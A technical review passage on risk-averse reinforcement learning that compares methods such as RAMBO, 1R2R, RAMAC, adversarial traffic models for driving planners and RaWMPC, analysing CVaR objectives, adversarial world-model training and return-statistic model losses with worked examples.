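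CODAC lowers the critic's predicted returns for actions the data does not cover. Its results vary a lot between tasks, with the best tail score on Currency Exchange but only half of 1R2R's score on HIV Treatment. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn an accurate return distribution from a fixed and very noisy dataset, which would fit the false spreads Prasad found in distributional heads. ORAAC did worse still, scoring zero on Currency Exchange, which means it never converted anything.

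A newer method, *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026), uses a diffusion model as its policy and trains it on the sum of two losses. One trains the policy to reproduce the actions in the dataset, and the other trains it to achieve a high CVaR, as estimated by a distributional critic. The imitation loss applies to the final action, whereas ORAAC imitates first and adjusts the action afterwards. If the good actions form a narrow band or several separate clusters, even a small adjustment can move an action away from those in the dataset.

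Fukazawa and colleagues measured how often this happens by counting the actions that were unusually far from any recorded action in a similar state. On the three Medium-Expert datasets, RAMAC chose such actions about 1% of the time, and ORAAC between 6% and 29%. They also prove a bound on what such a shift can do to the tail. For a score between $m$ and $M$ and two policies $p$ and $p'$ in the same state,

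$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(p)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(p')\big|\le\frac{M-m}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,p'),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn $p$ into $p'$. At $\alpha=0.1$, moving 1% of the probability can change CVaR by up to a tenth of the whole range of scores. A policy that optimises the tail therefore has more reason to stay near the data than one that optimises the mean.

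On robot tasks with random penalties, RAMAC had the best CVaR on all six datasets. On Hopper with Medium-Expert data, it averaged 801 over the worst tenth of episodes, compared with 375 for ORAAC. But RAMAC also had the best mean on all six, and FQL, which maximises the mean with a similarly flexible policy, beat both ORAAC and CODAC on CVaR on five of them. In these tests, how well a policy reproduces good behaviour from the data seems to matter at least as much as the risk measure it optimises.

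It is unclear how RAMAC would compare with 1R2R. RAMAC's main comparison omits 1R2R, and its benchmarks add random penalties to the reward, while 1R2R's make the robot's movement unpredictable. RAMAC avoids the errors of a learned model, but it can learn only from recorded transitions.

### The cost of applying risk at every step

All of 1R2R's caution comes from nested risk, which compounds from step to step. Just two steps can distort a decision. Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.1, and its backup then fails with probability 0.1. The return is 0 if both fail and 100 otherwise. At $\alpha=0.1$, static CVaR gives the double failure a weight of 0.1, for a value of 90. Nested CVaR gives it a weight of 1, for a value of 0, so the agent would prefer any guaranteed positive return to this system.

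The milder levels in 1R2R's experiments soften this over two steps. At $\alpha=0.5$, each failure gets a probability of 0.2, and the pair gets 0.04. But the factors multiply over longer episodes, so the probability of an unlucky path can rise more than tenfold after 4 steps at $\alpha=0.5$, 7 steps at $\alpha=0.7$ and 22 steps at $\alpha=0.9$. An episode of HIV Treatment has 50 steps. Short rollouts do not prevent this, because the critic passes the risk-averse values back from each step to the previous one. The real data in each batch weakens the effect by an amount that is hard to calculate, so in practice $\alpha$ has to be tuned.

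Rigter and colleagues still have good reasons for choosing nested risk. Nested risk penalises uncertainty at every step, which encourages the policy to stay near the data throughout the episode. It also only requires changing the model's predictions one step at a time. Static CVaR would require reweighting whole trajectories, and a learned model's errors build up over long rollouts.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, defend nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR, as an objective in its own right. They consider static CVaR suitable where bad outcomes are merely costly, as in finance, and iterated CVaR suitable where the agent must not enter a catastrophic state at any stage. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any moment, and whose policy should prevent a crash even if they do.

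This is persuasive for a single failure. But if a failure has probability 0.01 at each step and $\alpha$ is 0.01 or less, iterated CVaR can treat the controls as failing at every step of the flight. Perhaps no policy survives that, in which case careful and reckless policies get the same score.

Du and colleagues also work out how much experience an agent needs to learn under this objective. They assume that states and actions fit in a table and that the agent learns by acting in the environment. Let there be $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1. The *regret* is the agent's total shortfall in iterated CVaR compared with the best policy, added up over all episodes. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm keeps it below a multiple of

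$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{w_{\min}}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\right\}\cdot\frac{HS\sqrt{KHA}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $w_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability of any policy visiting any state at any given step. The regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

The factor in front reflects the compounding. Iterated CVaR can weight a state by up to $1/\alpha^{H-1}$ times its actual frequency, which is 1,000 times for $\alpha=0.1$ and $H=4$. The agent may therefore have to learn precisely about states it almost never sees.

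Du and colleagues prove that in general no algorithm can avoid this. They construct an environment with a chain of states in which each link has the same small probability $\mu$, greater than $\alpha$. The choice of action matters only in the last state, and the iterated CVaR of the whole episode depends on that choice. If $\mu=0.2$ and the chain has five states, the agent reaches the last one in one episode out of 625.

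For an offline agent, the dataset must already meet this requirement, because the agent cannot collect more data. A record of 10,000 episodes would contain about 16 visits to the last state, divided among all the actions available there. A nested objective therefore puts the most weight on the parts of the model trained on the least data, and 1R2R has to rely on the ensemble to detect that the data is scarce there.

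In the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the agent maximises the worst possible return. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because the agent only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. Du and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose total regret stays below a fixed limit, however many episodes it runs. The agent must still distinguish a next state that is unlikely from one that cannot occur. An online agent can try the action again to find out, but an offline agent has only the transitions in its dataset.

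## Training or steering the model to produce adverse futures

At each step, 1R2R chooses among next states that its model has already produced. If none of those candidates is a disaster, changing their weights cannot add one. The alternative is to change what the model produces.

CVaR's risk envelope only lets the adversary multiply probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. A limit on total variation distance caps how much probability the adversary can move, but lets it move that probability to any outcome. Suppose a model predicts that the fast route always returns 100, because its training data happened to contain no disasters. The route's CVaR is then 100 at every tail level. An adversary that can move a tenth of the probability to a return of 0 lowers the route's value to 90.

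One can also steer the model's sampling towards bad outcomes without changing its parameters. This can reach futures that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, but not ones the model cannot generate. StressDream, for instance, steers a video model towards plausible failures and trains policies on them.

### RAMBO's game against the model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, treat offline learning as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the model:

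$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\widehat T\in\mathcal M}V^\pi_{\widehat T},\qquad \mathcal M=\Big\{\widehat T:\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\widehat T_{\mathrm{MLE}},\widehat T)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}.$$

Here $V^\pi_{\widehat T}$ is the policy's expected return in the model $\widehat T$, and $\widehat T_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ is the model fitted by maximum likelihood. The limit $\xi$ applies to an average over the recorded states and actions, so it constrains $\widehat T$ tightly where data is plentiful and not at all where there is none.

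In the example, let $\xi=0.005$, and suppose half the records come from the fast route. An adversary that changes only this route can move $\sqrt{0.005/0.5}=0.1$ of the route's probability, which gives the value of 90. If only 1% of the records come from the fast route, the adversary can move 0.71 of the probability and lower the value to 29. With no records, it can lower the value to 0. The agent therefore avoids routes with few records, without estimating its uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues consider this an advantage because neural networks' uncertainty estimates can be unreliable.

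Uehara and Sun proposed this formulation and proved a guarantee for it. If the model can represent the true dynamics, they lie inside $\mathcal M$ with high probability, so the policy's value in the worst model is a lower bound on its true expected return.

Finding the worst model in $\mathcal M$ exactly is impractical, so RAMBO approximates the game:

1. Train seven networks by maximum likelihood and keep the best five.
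2. Roll out the current policy in the model for two or five steps, starting from recorded states.
3. Train the policy and the critic on batches that are half real and half synthetic.
4. Train the model to lower the policy's value while still predicting the recorded transitions.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The loss in step 4 adds one term to ordinary model fitting:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\lambda V^\pi_\phi-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\widehat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

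where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adversary. The gradient of the first part is

$$\nabla_\phi V^\pi_\phi=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V^\pi_\phi(s')-Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)\big)\nabla_\phi\log\widehat T_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with the model in place of the policy. $Q^\pi_\phi(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the average value after taking action $a$. If that average is 80 and the model samples one next state with value 60 and another with value 100, the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

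A single update can only favour outcomes that the model has sampled. But each of RAMBO's networks outputs a normal distribution, so favouring the worse samples shifts the whole distribution. After thousands of updates, the model can predict states that the original model would never have predicted.

In 2022, RAMBO averaged 68.9 across twelve standard offline robot datasets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best earlier method, MOReL, averaged 64.4. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9. RAMBO did worse than the model-free method CQL on the datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, averaging 82 to CQL's 102.

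Part of the gain comes from tuning. Rigter and colleagues ran three settings on each dataset and reported the best. One of the three had $\lambda=0$, which switches the adversary off, and it scored highest on four of the twelve datasets. When they chose the setting offline, using the size and stability of the critic's values, the average score was 65.5, still well above that of the version with no adversary.

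The robots in these tests move deterministically, so the improvement comes from avoiding errors in the model. Where the data already contains randomness, the likelihood term keeps the model close to the recorded frequencies, which may be why RAMBO improved tail returns so little on Currency Exchange.

A smaller experiment suggests that training the model gradually has an advantage. In a one-step problem whose data covered several separate ranges of actions, RAMBO scored 1.49 and COMBO, which lowers the critic's values directly, scored 1.41. COMBO's penalties created local peaks in the value function from the start, and the policy could get stuck on them. RAMBO starts out optimistic and becomes pessimistic as the model changes, similar to how Greenberg and colleagues' soft risk level starts from the mean.

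### A driving planner trained against its own traffic model

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) alter only the behaviour of other road users. They start from Plan-R1, a driving planner with a traffic model that predicts what those road users will do. The planner and the traffic model both work like language models, except that each token is a short movement from a fixed vocabulary of 1,024.

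The first stage makes the traffic model adversarial. It labels each road user as background or attacker, and the label changes that road user's predicted movements. The algorithm picks one attacker per scene and adds a second if a classifier predicts that doing so would make things worse for the planner. It measures each attacker's contribution by rerunning the scene with that attacker behaving ordinarily and comparing the planner's scores.

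Several measures keep the attacks plausible. Attackers use the same vocabulary of movements as ordinary traffic, and at most two can be active. A penalty keeps background traffic close to the original model, and attacker selection penalizes road users that leave the road, hit fixed objects or move in physically impossible ways.

In the second stage, the adversary stays fixed while the planner trains on three versions of each scene: ordinary traffic, one attacker and two attackers. The two attacked versions have probabilities $1-p$ and $p$, where $p$ is the classifier's estimate that the second attacker does extra harm. The planner then optimises CVaR over these two versions. If the worse version has probability $\mu$, its weight is

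$$w=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\mu}{\alpha}\Big\},$$

and the other version gets $1-w$. This is the risk envelope for two outcomes. Nie and colleagues use $\alpha=0.25$, so if the two-attacker version is the worse one and has $p=0.1$, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4. At $p=0.25$ or more, it gets all the weight.

This $p$ is not the probability that two drivers will block the car on a real road, so $\alpha=0.25$ does not mean the worst quarter of journeys. The CVaR applies within each scene, and the training loss averages over scenes, so a dangerous scene gets no more weight than a quiet one.

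"Worse" here means higher regret, which is how far the planner scores below a frozen copy of the original planner facing the same attack. Suppose two attackers cause an unavoidable crash and both planners score 20, while against one attacker the original scores 80 and the new planner 70. The regrets are 0 and 10, so training concentrates on the single attacker, where the new planner can improve. But the regret from the crash would still be zero if a better planner could have avoided it. If the single-attacker version has a probability of at least 0.25, training then gives the crash no weight.

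The main tests use nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded journeys, and InterPlan, which adds hazards such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes. Nie and colleagues also built a long-tail suite of 80 InterPlan scenes with pedestrians in the road. The trained adversary doesn't generate InterPlan's hazards, so InterPlan is a useful check on whether the training carries over to other hazards. PDM-Closed, in the last column, is a planner that follows hand-written rules.

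| Test | Plan-R1 | After adversarial training | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes, others replay recordings | 77.45 | 80.05 | 65.08 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, others react | 77.20 | 78.48 | 75.19 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, others react | 90.04 | 90.71 | 91.64 |
| InterPlan, full | 56.64 | 58.74 | 69.64 |
| InterPlan, long-tail | 34.89 | 40.70 | 45.93 |

The training helps most on the long-tail scenes, so it carries over to hazards that the adversary didn't create. The rule-based planner still does better on both InterPlan tests. On the long-tail suite, the new planner gained about 8 points when one pedestrian stepped out on a straight road, but less than 1 point when two stepped out in succession.

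Nie and colleagues also had the adversary control the traffic in a simulator and tested seven planners against it. All seven did worse than in ordinary traffic, including the six that weren't used to train the adversary. The adversarially trained planner was modestly more resistant than Plan-R1, losing 3.1 points rather than 4.2, but the other five planners lost between 1.3 and 3.0.

The tail objective accounts for much of the gain on nuPlan. When the planner minimised its average regret over the two attacked versions, it scored 76.8 on the hard scenes, slightly below the untrained planner. Setting $\alpha=1$ should be equivalent but gave 77.9, an unexplained difference of about one point. CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ scored at least 2 points higher than both.

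Freezing the adversary before training the planner also helped. Training the two in alternation, as in RAMBO, gave a score of 78.3, took more than twice as much computing time, and failed in one run out of three. But a frozen adversary can't adapt once the planner has learned to handle its attacks, so the theoretical guarantee covers only planners that stay close to the original.

### Making mistakes on purpose

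*Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents RaWMPC, in which the agent drives badly on purpose in a simulator so that its world model learns what happens next. Recordings of careful driving contain almost no crashes, so a model trained only on them is unlikely to predict one. RaWMPC does not use an adversary inside the model.

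To choose what to try, the agent samples 50 sequences of ten actions and ranks them by the cost its current model predicts. At first it carries out sequences picked at random. By the end of training, 30% of the sequences it carries out come from the five with the highest predicted cost, and the rest come from the five with the lowest. When it picks from the high-cost group, it chooses a sequence with predicted cost $C$ with probability proportional to $e^{C}$. A filter discards sequences with unrealistic jumps in the controls, because the model would learn little from the crashes they cause.

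Choosing dangerous actions more often gives the model more examples of them. This need not make it exaggerate their danger, because it predicts what happens given that an action is taken. RAMBO's adversarial training, in contrast, is designed to make the model predict worse outcomes than the data supports.

When driving, the agent compares ten candidate sequences and executes the one with the lowest cost

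$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\eta_k\Big(-D_k+\sum_j\lambda_jE_{k,j}\Big),$$

where $D_k$ is the progress made towards the destination at step $k$, $E_{k,j}$ is the predicted probability of event $j$, such as a collision, and $\eta_k$ gives less weight to later steps. The severities $\lambda_j$ are 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for violating a traffic sign and 30 for a collision. A 2% chance of a collision therefore costs as much as losing 0.6 units of distance. This is an average with hand-chosen penalties, not CVaR, so the caution comes from the penalties and from a model that has seen crashes.

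On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, RaWMPC scored 88.3 and completed 70.5% of the routes. The best earlier method, HiP-AD, scored 86.8 and completed 69.1%. On NAVSIM, which is built from real-world recordings, RaWMPC scored 91.3 and the best earlier method scored 90.3.

These leads are small, but the ablations show a clearer benefit from the deliberate mistakes:

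| Training actions | Driving score | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random, low-cost and high-cost | 88.3 | 70.5% |
| Random and low-cost only | 83.9 | 61.7% |
| Random only | 70.4 | 46.8% |

Replacing some of this practice with recordings of safe driving did not help much either. With total data fixed, raising the share of recordings from 10% to 30% lowered the score from 88.3 to 87.0.

RaWMPC's futures are as plausible as the simulator that produces them, so the method doesn't have to learn a plausibility limit from data. However, it needs an environment where the agent can crash, which makes it unsuitable for offline learning. Deliberate mistakes also mainly reveal hazards that the agent's own actions cause. The agent learns about hazards caused by others, such as a runaway trailer, only if the simulator includes them.

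### When data defines what is plausible

RAMBO and the adversarial traffic model both judge plausibility by recorded behaviour, so they can't tell a real hazard that nobody recorded from an impossible one. RAMBO's practical loss shows this for the fast route. Suppose the route makes up a share $w$ of the records, none of which contains a disaster, and the model is a simple table that gives a disaster probability $d$. For a policy that takes the fast route, the part of the loss that depends on $d$ is

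$$100\lambda(1-d)-w\log(1-d).$$

If $w$ is at least $100\lambda$, this is smallest at $d=0$. Otherwise the minimum is at $d=1-w/(100\lambda)$. With RAMBO's usual $\lambda=0.0003$, the cut-off is 3% of the records. (RAMBO rescales the values it uses, so the real cut-off would differ.)

If half the records come from the fast route, the disaster therefore keeps a probability of zero, although the theoretical limit with $\xi=0.005$ would allow 0.1. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the records cover 5,000 trips, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains a disaster, in which case the adversary leaves it out. If the route makes up only 1% of the records, the disaster gets a probability of two thirds even if the route is perfectly safe, because the size of the penalty depends on how much data there is rather than on how dangerous the route is.

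Raising $\lambda$ would bring in more unrecorded hazards, but Rigter and colleagues found that too high a value made training unstable and the critic's values extremely negative. The adversary can also miss hazards at the usual setting. In a set of maze tasks, RAMBO averaged 11 points and the model-free method IQL averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that model-based agents are too aggressive in these tasks and run into walls, which would mean the adversary did not make the walls look dangerous enough.

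The theoretical guarantee for the driving adversary includes an error term for possible attacks that the adversary cannot generate. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this coverage gap cannot be observed directly in practice. Part of the gap comes from the design, because the adversary controls only road users already in the scene and cannot, for example, make a ladder fall off a lorry.

The adversary also misses more damaging attacks that it could generate. In one test, Nie and colleagues sampled four attacks per scene and kept the most damaging. This nearly doubled the damage in the worst fifth of scenes, from 0.21 to 0.39 on the planner's reward scale. The traffic stayed just as close to the recorded paths, so the worse futures were equally plausible by that measure.

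There is evidence of the opposite error too. When the adversary controlled traffic in the simulator, feasibility checks rejected about half of its proposed movements and replaced them with ordinary ones, compared with about 6% for the ordinary traffic model. Nie and colleagues describe these checks only for the simulator, so the planner may have trained against many movements that the checks would have rejected. However, the checks could also have rejected some movements that real drivers make.

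Stronger attacks did not improve the planner. When Nie and colleagues relaxed the threshold for adding a second attacker, the share of scenes with two attackers rose from 34% to 52%, and the planner's score fell from 80.1 to 79.2 on hard scenes and from 90.7 to 90.2 on random ones. Training also includes a separate penalty for driving worse in ordinary traffic. Removing this penalty left the hard-scene score almost unchanged, at 80.2, but lowered the random-scene score to 88.6. Without the penalty, training for robustness apparently makes everyday driving worse, and not only by making the planner too cautious, since its collision score also got worse.

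The realism measures cannot establish which attacks are possible. Distance from the recorded paths, for example, would count a real but unrecorded manoeuvre as unrealistic. The adversary's traffic strayed about 1.5 times as far from those paths as the ordinary model's did, and traffic from a more aggressive search, based on an earlier generator called KING, strayed about five times as far. Training planners against the more aggressive search might have shown whether its attacks are useful or impossible, but Nie and colleagues report no such test.

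RaWMPC still raises false alarms despite its simulator, because the learned model has to generalise from the crashes it has seen. The model predicted 99% of collisions with pedestrians, but only 52% of its pedestrian alarms were correct. It predicted 84% of collisions with vehicles, and 62% of its vehicle alarms were correct. Sun and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed hazards, and the false alarms don't seem to have made the agent especially slow. Its efficiency score, which reflects progress, was 207, compared with 203 for HiP-AD, although one other method reached 244.

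Performance fell more in unfamiliar conditions. When Sun and colleagues trained RaWMPC only in sunshine and tested it in rain, it scored 41.4, compared with 53.7 when the training included rain. The version trained only in sunshine still did better than the three other methods in the same test, but it completed only 11% of the routes.

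## Learning a model that is accurate for the chosen risk measure

Kastner and colleagues argue for fitting the model to the data with a training loss that penalises the errors most likely to mislead a risk-averse planner, rather than making the model pessimistic as RAMBO does. In their view, the loss has to suit the risk measure because a model that is good enough for maximising the mean can be useless for avoiding the worst outcomes.

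Maximum likelihood, the usual loss, doesn't weight details by how much they matter for the decision. That does no harm if the data is plentiful and the network can represent everything about the environment. Kastner and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic in general. When a model can't get everything right, reducing some errors means accepting others.

Suppose the fast route returns 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 otherwise, and a model of it also predicts the colour of the next car. The model puts the probability of disaster (a return of 0) at 0.01 instead of 0.02, and the share of dark cars at 50% instead of 60%. The disaster error adds 0.004 to the average loss per trip, and the colour error adds 0.020. If the network has the capacity to correct only one of them, maximum likelihood training will correct the colour error. The model will then still give the fast route a CVaR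 of 90 at $\alpha=0.1$, so the agent will wrongly prefer it to the safe route, which always returns 85.

### Models that get only the average right

One way to focus a model on the decision is to require correct values and nothing else. Grimm and colleagues call a model *proper value equivalent* if every policy has the same expected return in the model as in the world:

$$V^\pi_{\widehat T}(s)=V^\pi(s)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every state }s.$$

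Here $\widehat T$ covers the model's rewards as well as its transitions. Such a model can omit the colour of cars. Grimm and colleagues proved that a policy that maximises mean return in the model also maximises it in the world.

Kastner and colleagues show with a small example why this isn't enough for a risk-averse agent. The example has one state, two actions and $\gamma=1/2$. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 0. Action $b$ gives $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so always choosing it produces a return that is uniform on $[-2,2]$. Both actions have an expected return of 0, so a model in which $b$ also always gives 0 is value equivalent. The true CVaR of always choosing $b$ is $-2(1-\alpha)$, or $-1.8$ at $\alpha=0.1$, but in the model it is 0. A planner that uses the model rates the two actions equally and may well choose $b$.

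The problem can occur without the tie in this example. A model in which the fast route always returns 98 is also value equivalent. Its CVaR for the fast route is 98 at every tail level, so the agent always chooses that route over the safe one. This choice lowers the agent's actual CVaR by 5 points at $\alpha=0.1$, 25 at $\alpha=0.05$ and 85 at $\alpha=0.02$.

By the general theorem, value-equivalent models are sufficient only for risk measures that are increasing functions of the mean. The proof uses any two return distributions that have the same mean but that a risk measure rates differently. Each is the reward distribution for one action in a one-step problem. The value-equivalent model replaces both with their mean, so it gives no way to tell which action is better. RiskZero avoids this problem by predicting return distributions.

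Kastner and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an agent can lose. In the first version of the paper, Kastner and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the best outcomes that the risk measure ignores, which is $1-\alpha$ for CVaR. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, there is an environment with a value-equivalent model in which the planner's choice can fall short of the best policy by at least

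$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

In the two-action example, this is $2(1-\alpha)$, exactly the loss from choosing $b$. A more risk-averse agent can lose more.

The later version extends the bound to risk measures that give the best outcomes a weight of up to $\delta$, on a scale where the mean gives every outcome a weight of 1. The extension has two mistakes. Its definition counts $\varepsilon$ from the worst outcomes upwards, while the proof counts from the best outcomes downwards, as the first version did. The new bound, which multiplies $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ by $\varepsilon(1-\delta(1-\varepsilon))$, is also too high. With $\delta=1$ it implies a loss even for an agent that maximises the mean, which contradicts Grimm and colleagues' theorem. The proof uses weights that add up to more than one. Correcting them changes the factor to $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$, which is zero for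 the mean. For CVaR, $\delta$ is 0 and all the versions agree.

### Matching the distribution, or parts of it

The obvious fix is to require the model to match the whole return distribution. A model is *proper distribution equivalent* if, for every policy and starting state, the return has the same distribution in the model as in the world. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the world, whatever the risk measure. The model can still ignore the colour of cars and treat a landslide and a flood as the same event if they have the same effect on returns.

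Kastner and colleagues state this theorem only for stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. This restriction can exclude the best policy for static CVaR, as it can in RiskZero. When no stationary policy is best from every starting state, they prove the weaker result that a policy that beats another in the model also beats it in the world.

Return distributions have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so Kastner and colleagues don't try to match them exactly. Instead, the user picks a list of statistics $\psi=(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_m)$, such as the mean and the mean square, and the model has to get those right for every policy. Choosing only the mean gives value equivalence again. The guarantee then covers any risk measure $\rho$ that is a linear combination of the chosen statistics:

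$$\rho(Z)=c_0+c_1\psi_1(Z)+\dots+c_m\psi_m(Z).$$

The linear form is stricter than necessary, because a model that gets the statistics right for every policy also gets every function of them right. This matters for one of the paper's own examples, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The variance involves the square of the mean, so it is not a linear combination of the mean and the mean square, but a model that matches both also gets the variance right.

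To train a small tabular model, Kastner and colleagues use the loss

$$L(\widehat T)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\|\psi^\pi-\big(B^\pi_{\widehat T}\big)^k\psi^\pi\Big\|^2,$$

where $\psi^\pi$ lists the true statistics of the return from every state under policy $\pi$, and $B^\pi_{\widehat T}$ is the Bellman update for those statistics under the model. The loss starts from the true statistics, applies the model's update $k$ times, and measures how far they have moved. A correct model leaves them where they were.

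On the fast route, the true mean is 98 and the true mean square is 9,800. A model in which the route always returns 98 gets the mean right but has a mean square of 9,604. The mean squares differ by 196, the true variance of the return, so the loss is no longer zero.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so in practice $\Pi$ is a random sample of them. The loss also works best for statistics, such as moments, that the agent can calculate one step at a time from the same statistics at the next state. Quantiles can't be calculated this way, because the lowest tenth of outcomes before a random event depends on more than the lowest tenth after each result.

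### What two moments leave out

Kastner and colleagues' tabular models match the mean and the mean square of the return, and the planner then optimises CVaR. CVaR is not a linear combination of these two moments, or any other function of them, so the optimality theorem doesn't apply. The fast route has a standard deviation of 14, and these three distributions all have its mean and standard deviation:

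| Return | CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ | CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.98, otherwise 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 96 with probability 0.98, otherwise 196 | 96 | 96 |
| Normal distribution | about 73 | about 64 |

The first row is the fast route, and the second is its mirror image, with a rare windfall instead of a rare disaster. A model that predicts the windfall has zero loss on both moments, and an agent using it takes the fast route at every tail level. With the normal distribution, which 1R2R's networks would fit, the agent takes the safe route at both levels in the table, despite the distribution's errors.

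In general, a return with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can have a CVaR as low as

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

or as high as just under the mean. For the fast route's two moments, the range at $\alpha=0.1$ is from 56 to almost 98. The safe route's 85 lies well inside it, so the moments don't even settle which route is better. At $\alpha=0.02$ the lower limit is 0, so the fast route is the worst case that its moments allow.

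A third moment would distinguish the three distributions, but no fixed number of moments determines CVaR in general, and sample estimates of high moments depend on a few extreme returns. Quantiles are a more natural choice. If the agent estimates CVaR by averaging its five lowest quantiles, the estimate is a linear combination of the statistics the model must match, so the theorem applies. It then guarantees the policy with the best estimated CVaR, but the estimate can still be inaccurate if there are too few quantiles.

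### The loss for neural networks

With a neural network, the agent doesn't know the true statistics $\psi^\pi$. It uses a distributional value head $\psi_\omega$, such as the one in QR-DQN, which it trains alongside the policy. Kastner and colleagues give this loss for the model:

$$L(\widehat T)=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|\psi_\omega(s')-\psi_\omega(\tilde s')\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the recorded next state and $\tilde s'$ is a next state drawn from the model for the same state and action. The model doesn't have to reproduce the recorded state, only a state with a similar return distribution. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, much as in MBPO.

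The model can therefore only be as good as the value head. Prasad found that such heads often predict spreads that aren't there, and this loss would teach the model to preserve the differences between those false predictions. The method is also somewhat circular, because the agent needs to know the return distribution to learn the model that is supposed to help find it. The model's contribution is more training data from the same amount of experience.

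The formula has a more basic problem in random environments, because it compares individual draws. Take the last state before the junction on the fast route, where the road ahead is clear with probability 0.98 and blocked otherwise. If the road is clear, every quantile of the remaining return is 100, and if it is blocked, every quantile is 0. Suppose the model predicts a blocked road with probability $d$. The recorded road and the simulated one differ with probability $0.02(1-d)+0.98\,d$, and a difference costs $100^2$, so the average loss per quantile is

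$$200+9{,}600\,d.$$

The loss is lowest at $d=0$, where the model never predicts a blocked road. That model has a loss of 200, while the correct model, with $d=0.02$, has a loss of 392. A model that always predicts a state with a guaranteed return of 98 has a slightly lower loss, 196, and this is the value-equivalent model that Kastner and colleagues set out to improve on. So even when the data contains the hazard, the loss as published trains the model to leave it out.

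Averaging $\psi_\omega(\tilde s')$ over many simulated states before comparing would help. With the mean and the mean square as statistics, the model that predicts a certain 98 and the model with no blocked road would both have a higher loss than the correct model. With quantiles, the correct model and the one that predicts a certain 98 would tie, because averaging the quantiles of a clear road and a blocked one gives 98 for every quantile. Maximum likelihood has neither problem, because the best prediction for $d$ under that loss is the recorded frequency.

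### Tests in small worlds and option trading

Kastner and colleagues first tested the approach in three small grid worlds. In Four Rooms, the agent slips and moves in a random direction 20% of the time. Some states give a small reward if it moves as intended and a large penalty if it slips. The average is slightly positive, so an agent that maximises the mean has reason to walk through them. In Windy Cliffs, the agent walks along a cliff edge and moves in a random direction a third of the time. In Frozen Lake, it crosses ice with holes and moves as intended only a third of the time.

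For each of the three worlds, Kastner and colleagues fitted one model by maximum likelihood, one to be value equivalent, and one to match two moments for 1,000 randomly chosen policies. They planned for CVaR in each model and in the true environment, then measured the resulting policies' real CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ over 1,000 episodes. They repeated this for 20 learned models of each kind. The two-moment models led to better policies than the value-equivalent ones in all three worlds, but the results are shown only in graphs, without numbers for the size of the gap.

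These experiments are mild tests of whether two moments are enough. At $\alpha=0.5$ the objective covers the worst half of episodes, not just a few rare ones. Kastner and colleagues describe Frozen Lake as a task where an episode can return only $-1$, 0 or 1. If the model is also limited to these three returns, the mean and the mean square determine all three probabilities, so a model that matches both moments matches the whole distribution. An environment with a rare and much larger loss would be a harder test.

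In the option-trading test, the agent chooses when to exercise an American call option, which lets it buy a share at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. It sees the share price and the time left. It trains on simulated prices that follow geometric Brownian motion, a standard random walk, and is tested on real prices of ten Dow Jones shares from 2016 to 2019. Kastner and colleagues compared Lim and Malik's model-free version of QR-DQN with two extensions of it, one with a value-equivalent model and one with a model trained on return statistics. They trained policies at ten tail levels, with ten runs each and only 10,000 interactions per run.

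The model trained on return statistics improved on the model-free algorithm at every tail level below about 0.8. As the theory predicts, the value-equivalent model did poorly at low tail levels, although it had the same amount of experience to learn from. The test on real prices is welcome because the other experiments train and test in the same simulator. The neural-network loss favours models with too little randomness, so its success here needs explanation. Perhaps the real transitions in the training data preserved enough randomness, or the code averages over several simulated states.

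The later version of the paper adds a comparison with maximum likelihood in the same trading task. Kastner and colleagues added two and then six dimensions to the state that were irrelevant to the decision. The advantage of the model trained on return statistics grew with the number of irrelevant dimensions. This supports their argument about limited capacity, but it doesn't show that a large model trained by maximum likelihood on relevant inputs would do worse.

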